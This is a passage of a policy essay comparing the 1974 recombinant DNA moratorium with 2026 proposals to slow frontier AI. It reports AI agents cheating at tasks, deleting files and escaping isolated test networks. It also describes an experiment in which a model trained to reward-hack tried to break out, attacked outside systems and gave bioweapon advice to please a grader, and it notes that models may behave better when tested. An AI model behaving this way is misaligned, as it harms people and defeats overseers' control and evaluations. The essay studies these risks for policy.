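Waiting to regulate makes sense only if the safety research is under way. Public figures on spending for that research are old and indirect. In 2024 the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University estimated that safety accounted for about 2% of published AI research. That estimate leaves out unpublished work inside companies, and it depends on what counts as safety research, since work that makes an agent cheat less also makes it more useful.

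AI companies do not always give safety research the resources they promise. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. In May 2024, Fortune reported that the team had never received that share. OpenAI had already dissolved the team by then.

Total investment has grown since then. The 2026 Singapore Consensus forecasts that AI investment this year will exceed the GDP of a top-30 economy. The organisers held the meeting behind it partly to persuade governments and companies to let safety research keep pace. If safety's share of the effort were still near 2%, doubling it would leave about 96% for other AI work.

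Governments can fund more research without restricting anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor want them to, especially on neglected questions such as how criminals actually use AI. A legislature that postpones rules to wait for research, but doesn't fund any, delays the rules without advancing the research.

### Access and bad news

Researchers can't buy access to an unreleased model, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Some research may have to wait for rules that compel access, which would reverse the order that research-first advocates propose.

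Their best answer is that voluntary access is growing. According to the OECD article, 11 jurisdictions have AI safety institutes or similar bodies, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary framework for the government to test frontier models. Gray Swan published its results without a law compelling anyone. But outsiders, who can test released models whenever they like, still need the company's consent to get access to unreleased ones.

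Companies also have weak incentives to publish bad news. InternetUA reports that most public data on the safety of AI models comes from their developers. A developer that publishes a finding of a 60% cheating rate can expect to lose customers and perhaps to receive a subpoena.

Competition can also encourage developers to make their models safer. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places in Gray Swan's ranking, which is good advertising for both. A business will hesitate to buy an agent that deletes other teams' files, and the Singapore contributors consider doubts about reliability a leading obstacle to adoption. This incentive is strongest when the customer suffers the harm and much weaker when a third party does, as Hugging Face did, because no buyer was choosing between products on that basis.

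### Pricing a disaster before it happens

In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Daniel Carpenter (2026) argues that governments can weigh a risk before they have experience of it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 led many insurers to stop covering terrorism, Congress created a programme in 2002 to share the losses from future attacks. For years the federal government has required insurers to estimate the cost of hypothetical attacks, and Carpenter wants it to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

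Such an exercise can estimate the cost of a described event, such as an AI-run cyberattack that disables a region's hospitals for a week, without anyone knowing how likely the event is. The estimate helps a legislator weigh a rule's cost against the loss it might prevent. If the loss were $50 billion, an invented figure, a rule that costs $100 million a year would have to lower the yearly chance of the event by more than 0.2 percentage points to save more than it costs.

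Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to calculations of this kind, arguing that a sound probability needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker. AI catastrophes have neither, so estimates vary by orders of magnitude. They add that the costs and benefits of a policy are just as uncertain, and that a restriction might make a disaster more likely.

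Carpenter's exercise avoids only part of this objection by pricing the loss instead of predicting it. If insurers put the loss anywhere from $5 billion to $500 billion, the reduction needed to justify the same rule would range from 2 percentage points down to 0.02, which leaves plenty of room for disagreement. The exercise should work best for cyberattacks, because insurers have paid claims for them before, and worst for a system that nobody can stop.

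Gabriel Weil has proposed going further and requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that misjudged a developer's safety would lose its own money, whereas an auditor chosen by the developer might be rewarded for the same mistake with another contract. But no insurer can pay for a loss larger than its capital. Even for terrorism, the government had to agree to share the losses, and did so only after a disaster showed how large they could be.

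## Proposals to slow AI until safety research catches up, and the DNA precedent

In 1974, biologists stopped some of their own genetic experiments until they could learn more about the dangers, even though the technology was promising and had not yet hurt anyone. People who want safety research to come before more capable AI are asking for something similar on a much larger scale.

### The halt of 1974

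Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms, and bacteria that take it in copy it as they multiply. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. By the end of 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had developed a method for making recombinant DNA that was simple enough for many laboratories to use.

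In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signers acknowledged that the risks they feared had not been demonstrated. They wanted the halt to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the resulting DNA molecules from spreading.

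The halt lasted seven months, and there is no public record of anyone breaking it. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the halt with precautions that grew stricter as the estimated risk rose. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and biological ones, such as weakened strains of bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The participants still ruled out a few experiments, including some with DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

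The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into detailed guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment from P1 to P4. Researchers who broke the rules could lose their NIH funding, but the guidelines did not bind private companies.

### The dispute in Cambridge

That summer Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of its biologists objected, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings. In July the city council voted to halt P3 and P4 work in the city for three months, and it later extended the halt.

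The council gave the question to a board of residents, including a nurse, a physician and a structural engineer, none of whom worked in the field. After hearing scientists on both sides, the board recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with extra safeguards. The council wrote these requirements into law the next month. Unlike the guidelines, the law covered companies as well as universities. Congress considered bills in 1977 that would have done the same nationally, but passed none.

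The residents reached a workable decision without becoming biologists, though they could build on NIH's technical work. A city council deciding on AI today would have no comparable containment rules to adopt.

### The experiments that loosened the rules

Researchers studied the hazards while the rules were in force. Most of the work used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that had lived in laboratories for decades. Tests on volunteers had already suggested that K-12 did not establish itself in the human gut. In June 1977, infectious disease specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that adding foreign DNA to K-12 was very unlikely to turn it into an epidemic strain.

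Scientists at NIH then tested a bad case by putting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into K-12 under the strictest containment. They chose polyoma because a tiny dose infects a mouse, so even a weak effect would show. They reported in 1979 that mice given living bacteria with a single copy of the viral DNA did not become infected. Some other preparations did infect mice, but far less efficiently than the virus itself. The critics Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon replied in *Nature* that these infections deserved more attention.

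NIH relaxed its guidelines in January 1979, and a year later it allowed most work with E. coli K-12 at the lowest level of containment. In 1982 it rejected a proposal to make the rules voluntary, but replaced the remaining bans with case-by-case review.

The polyoma test was a kind of experiment that Berg and the others had asked scientists to defer in 1974. If the halt had been total and permanent, nobody could have gathered the evidence that justified relaxing it.

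The rules hindered some research. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team from Harvard had to take its attempt to copy the human insulin gene to a military laboratory in England, because the work required the highest level of containment. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded, was first to make human insulin. It used synthetic DNA, which avoided the strictest rules. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to think the alarm was a mistake. Since the feared hazards never appeared, the case is good evidence that precautions can be temporary, but not that they prevented a disaster.

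### What the AI proposals would require

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses people at nearly all mental work. The ban would stay in place until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and political strategist Steve Bannon. The statement does not explain how a regulator would tell whether a company was building superintelligence.

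Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Reason reported that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It objected that the bill would criminalise AI already in use. This is a real difficulty, because a regulator needs warning signs that appear before the dangerous system does, but a broad list of them will also catch ordinary products. Casar has since prioritised a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

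The most detailed proposal is Plan A, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as *AI 2040*. In it, governments delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The United States and China also adopt "mutually assured compute destruction", a version of nuclear deterrence based on threats to AI computing power. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, and think superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, admits to being very uncertain about the best strategy and wants others to work out rival plans in the same detail.

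On 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Willison (2026). They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter called for preparations that would make a coordinated slowdown possible. Don't Worry About the Vase's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it.

The calls became more urgent in September. Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to continue at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Alignment means making AI systems behave as people intend. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills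 everyone within ten years above 10%.

Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democracies coordinate limits on the pace of AI, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk responded that "Dario is right" and that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was considering a slowdown.

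Amodei thinks a pause in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute first called for one, would have taught researchers little because the models of the time could not act as agents or deceive people in any significant way. Today's models can do both, and he thinks an extra year or two of research might greatly reduce the risk. His argument is plausible for laboratory work, but governments could have used a pause in 2023 to build the testing bodies and inspection methods that a slowdown now requires.

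In November Amodei added a plan for legislation, with rules on risk assessment, audits, outside evaluators, the use of AI to improve AI, and the overall pace of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants AI to advance more slowly, whereas the superintelligence statement would stop the development of one kind of AI.

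### What OpenAI and Anthropic slowed

Both companies slowed some of their work in 2026, mostly after the summer's break-ins. The table draws on OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), Anthropic's August account of its safety work, and Parekh's *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data.

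| Company | What it slowed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to the environments in which it trains models by reinforcement learning | About a month from April |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August |
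| Anthropic | Use of a new frontier model to improve the next one | 14 days |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

These delays are short compared with the pace of AI. At METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months, 14 days is about an eighth of a doubling and six weeks is a little over a third. These figures may overstate the slowdown, because a company can continue other research while one part of its work waits. Parekh reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help improve its successor. Ninety days would be about four-fifths of a doubling.

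The pauses changed how the companies work. During its April freeze, Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of the training environments it was using, and it reinstated those only after repairs. OpenAI now monitors much more of its training, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. It also slowed development of its Astra model after 7 August, when it said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities. It released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks later, on 3 September.

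Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted in September that neither company was stopping. *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems* suggests that slowing down alone is hard for a company even when it would serve its commercial interests, so it must be harder when slowing down costs the company money.

### How the two periods compare

By September 2026, Anthropic had set out a path to a value above $2 trillion in a leaked prospectus, where it also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

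| | Recombinant DNA in the 1970s | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Many university laboratories, most of them dependent on a few public funders | A few large companies, mainly in the United States and China |
| Commercial stakes | Small in 1974; Genentech dates from 1976 | Company values in the trillions of dollars |
| Ability to verify | Funders could inspect laboratories and withdraw grants | Outsiders mostly need a company's consent |
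| Safe tests of the hazard | Weakened bacteria in sealed laboratories | Isolated networks, which agents have escaped, and simulations |

AI should be easier to slow than DNA research in one respect, because an agreement among a handful of companies would cover most frontier models, while the 1974 pause needed hundreds of biologists to cooperate. But most of those biologists had little to lose except time, and their funders could punish them if they refused. No funder has that kind of power over the leading AI companies, whose investors expect growth.

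Anthropic has run an AI experiment that resembles the polyoma test. It deliberately trained a model in 80 environments that rewarded cheating, then placed it in simulations of the summer's incidents. Another AI simulated the results of every action, so nothing the model did could reach a real system. The model tried to break out and attack outside computers, and it gave advice on making biological weapons when that would satisfy an automated grader. Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly in the same simulations.

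Researchers can test some AI hazards in simulations without endangering anyone. But unlike a mouse in an experiment, an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would, so a bad result is more informative than a good one.

### Rivals, China and the problem of checking

The most common objection to slowing down is that rivals would carry on. Senator Ernst raised it at the September hearing, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did so the same month. Anthropic had addressed this objection in June. According to Quartz (2026), the company thought several leading developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes such an agreement as an extremely complex form of arms control and concludes that the race can't slow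 down.

The history of biology partly supports this objection. In the 1970s the Soviet Union joined a treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly built a large programme to develop them, partly with genetic engineering. The Asilomar precautions did not stop it, and the treaty had no inspectors who could have found it.

One reply is that a slowdown need not last until China agrees. A country six months ahead can use some of that lead to work on safety and still be in front, although each month it uses shortens the lead. Amodei wants to preserve the American lead by keeping restrictions on chip exports to China. But China may be less willing to cooperate on safety with a country that is trying to hold it back.

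A second reply is that rivals can cooperate without trusting each other. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes shared warning signs and brakes that both sides can enforce. The two countries have made a little progress. AI topped the agenda for September's meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (Atlantic Council, 2026). Amodei reports that the White House then took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline can help contain an accident, but neither country can use it to check what the other is training.

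Plan A takes a more radical approach to checking compliance. It would make public almost everything an AI researcher could see, including code, designs and results, but keep the trained models themselves locked away (Cotra, 2026, *Total research transparency would be nice*). Rival companies could then spot violations, and regulators would not have to foresee every loophole. But companies would lose most of their trade secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead. Cotra expects governments will probably have to settle for a more limited system based on outside auditors.

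Britain is pursuing a looser agreement, closer to California's disclosure laws than to a pause. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

### What delay would cost

If AI turns out as useful as its supporters hope, people will die because it was slowed down. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

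Suppose, as an invented example, that advanced AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year. A one-year delay would then cost 10 million lives. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the delay would save lives on average only if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than

10 million / 8 billion = 0.125 percentage points.

For someone who puts the risk at 10%, a year's delay would be worthwhile only if the research done in that time removed at least about one-eightieth of the risk. If the risk is put at 0.1%, the delay could not be worthwhile even if it removed the risk completely. The calculation counts only deaths among people alive now, and it assumes that the delay postpones all the benefits of AI. A ban limited to superintelligence would delay fewer benefits than a halt to all progress, because hospitals could continue to use existing AI.

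The calculation also shows that a pause leads to more deaths and no benefit if nobody uses the time to make AI safer, which is a weakness of any pause not tied to research.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics think AI companies exaggerate the danger because a frightening product sounds powerful. Others think companies want strict rules that smaller rivals can't meet. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted both accusations after Amodei called for mandatory safety tests in June. Months earlier, Quartz had mocked one of his essays as an urgent warning "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital".

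Critics can point to some of the companies' conduct. New York legislator Alex Bores pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits in several states, including Massachusetts. When Amodei announced Anthropic's delays on 30 November, the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading. Investors may have liked the caution or concluded that a six-week delay would hurt very little, and one morning's trading isn't enough to tell which.

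On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported that signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. Since they disagree about how fast AI should advance, their number is stronger evidence of distrust of Anthropic than of support for any particular policy.

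Amodei defends Anthropic by arguing that a careful company at the front can pull its rivals towards safer practices. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that Anthropic has made mistakes. He and his critics therefore agree on many of the facts about what Anthropic is doing, but disagree about whether its presence in the race reduces the risk.

Employees' warnings are harder to dismiss as marketing. Robert O'Callahan, who signed the July letter, writes in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that everyone he knows among the signers is sincere. He suspects that some critics look for hidden motives because the alternative is disturbing. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic, which is better evidence of sincerity than a signature. But neither sincerity nor a commercial motive shows whether a warning is correct. A legislature can avoid judging motives by asking for evidence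 that outsiders can check.

### What evidence could end a pause

The scientists of 1974 said their halt could end once the hazards were better understood or adequately contained. Both conditions were vague, but within a year people who understood the experiments had turned them into levels of precaution, which NIH could lower as results came in.

The AI proposals are less clear about what would end a pause. The superintelligence statement requires a scientific consensus but doesn't specify who would declare one. OpenAI paused its largest training run until it had "more evidence of alignment", without saying how much would be enough. Anthropic required reassigned teams to meet strict conditions before returning to their normal work, but its account doesn't list the conditions. A waiting period of 60 or 90 days has a definite end, but it expires regardless of test results unless the law allows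 an extension.

A precise threshold for loss of control may be premature, since Cotra sees no settled way to measure that risk. But some useful conditions are already possible. Researchers could give evaluators a model with a hidden tendency to cheat, like the one Anthropic trained, and see whether the evaluators detect it. If they don't, their approval of another model means little. Developers could also have their strongest models try to escape from a sealed test network, and delay riskier training until the network contains them. A regulator could then relax the rules for one kind of work at a time, as NIH did.

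However, it would have to repeat the tests more often than NIH did, because AI companies replace their models within months. K-12 stayed much the same from year to year, so evidence about it remained useful.
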